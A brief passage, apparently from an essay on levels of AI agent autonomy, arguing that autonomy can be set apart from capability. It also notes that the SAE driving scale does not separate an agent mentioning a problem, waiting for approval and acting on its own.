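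An agent also doesn't have to stay at one level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues show how developers could build the same agent, with the same abilities, at any of five levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an older scale by Morris and colleagues in which autonomy rises with capability. The newer view seems more useful for safety because it lets developers require even a very capable agent to ask before acting. The students who used OpenClaw would probably have wanted one level for searching files and another for sending email.

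The SAE scale also does not distinguish advice from action, because collision warnings and emergency braking are both Level 0. *Toward AI standardization* (2025) notes that the scale makes clear who is mainly responsible for control but does not describe how people and AI systems interact from moment to moment. It adds that existing standards may not specify how a system should escalate from a gentle alert to forced braking. Developers of AI agents must likewise decide whether an agent should mention a problem, wait for approval or act, and they cannot make that decision from levels borrowed from the SAE scale alone.
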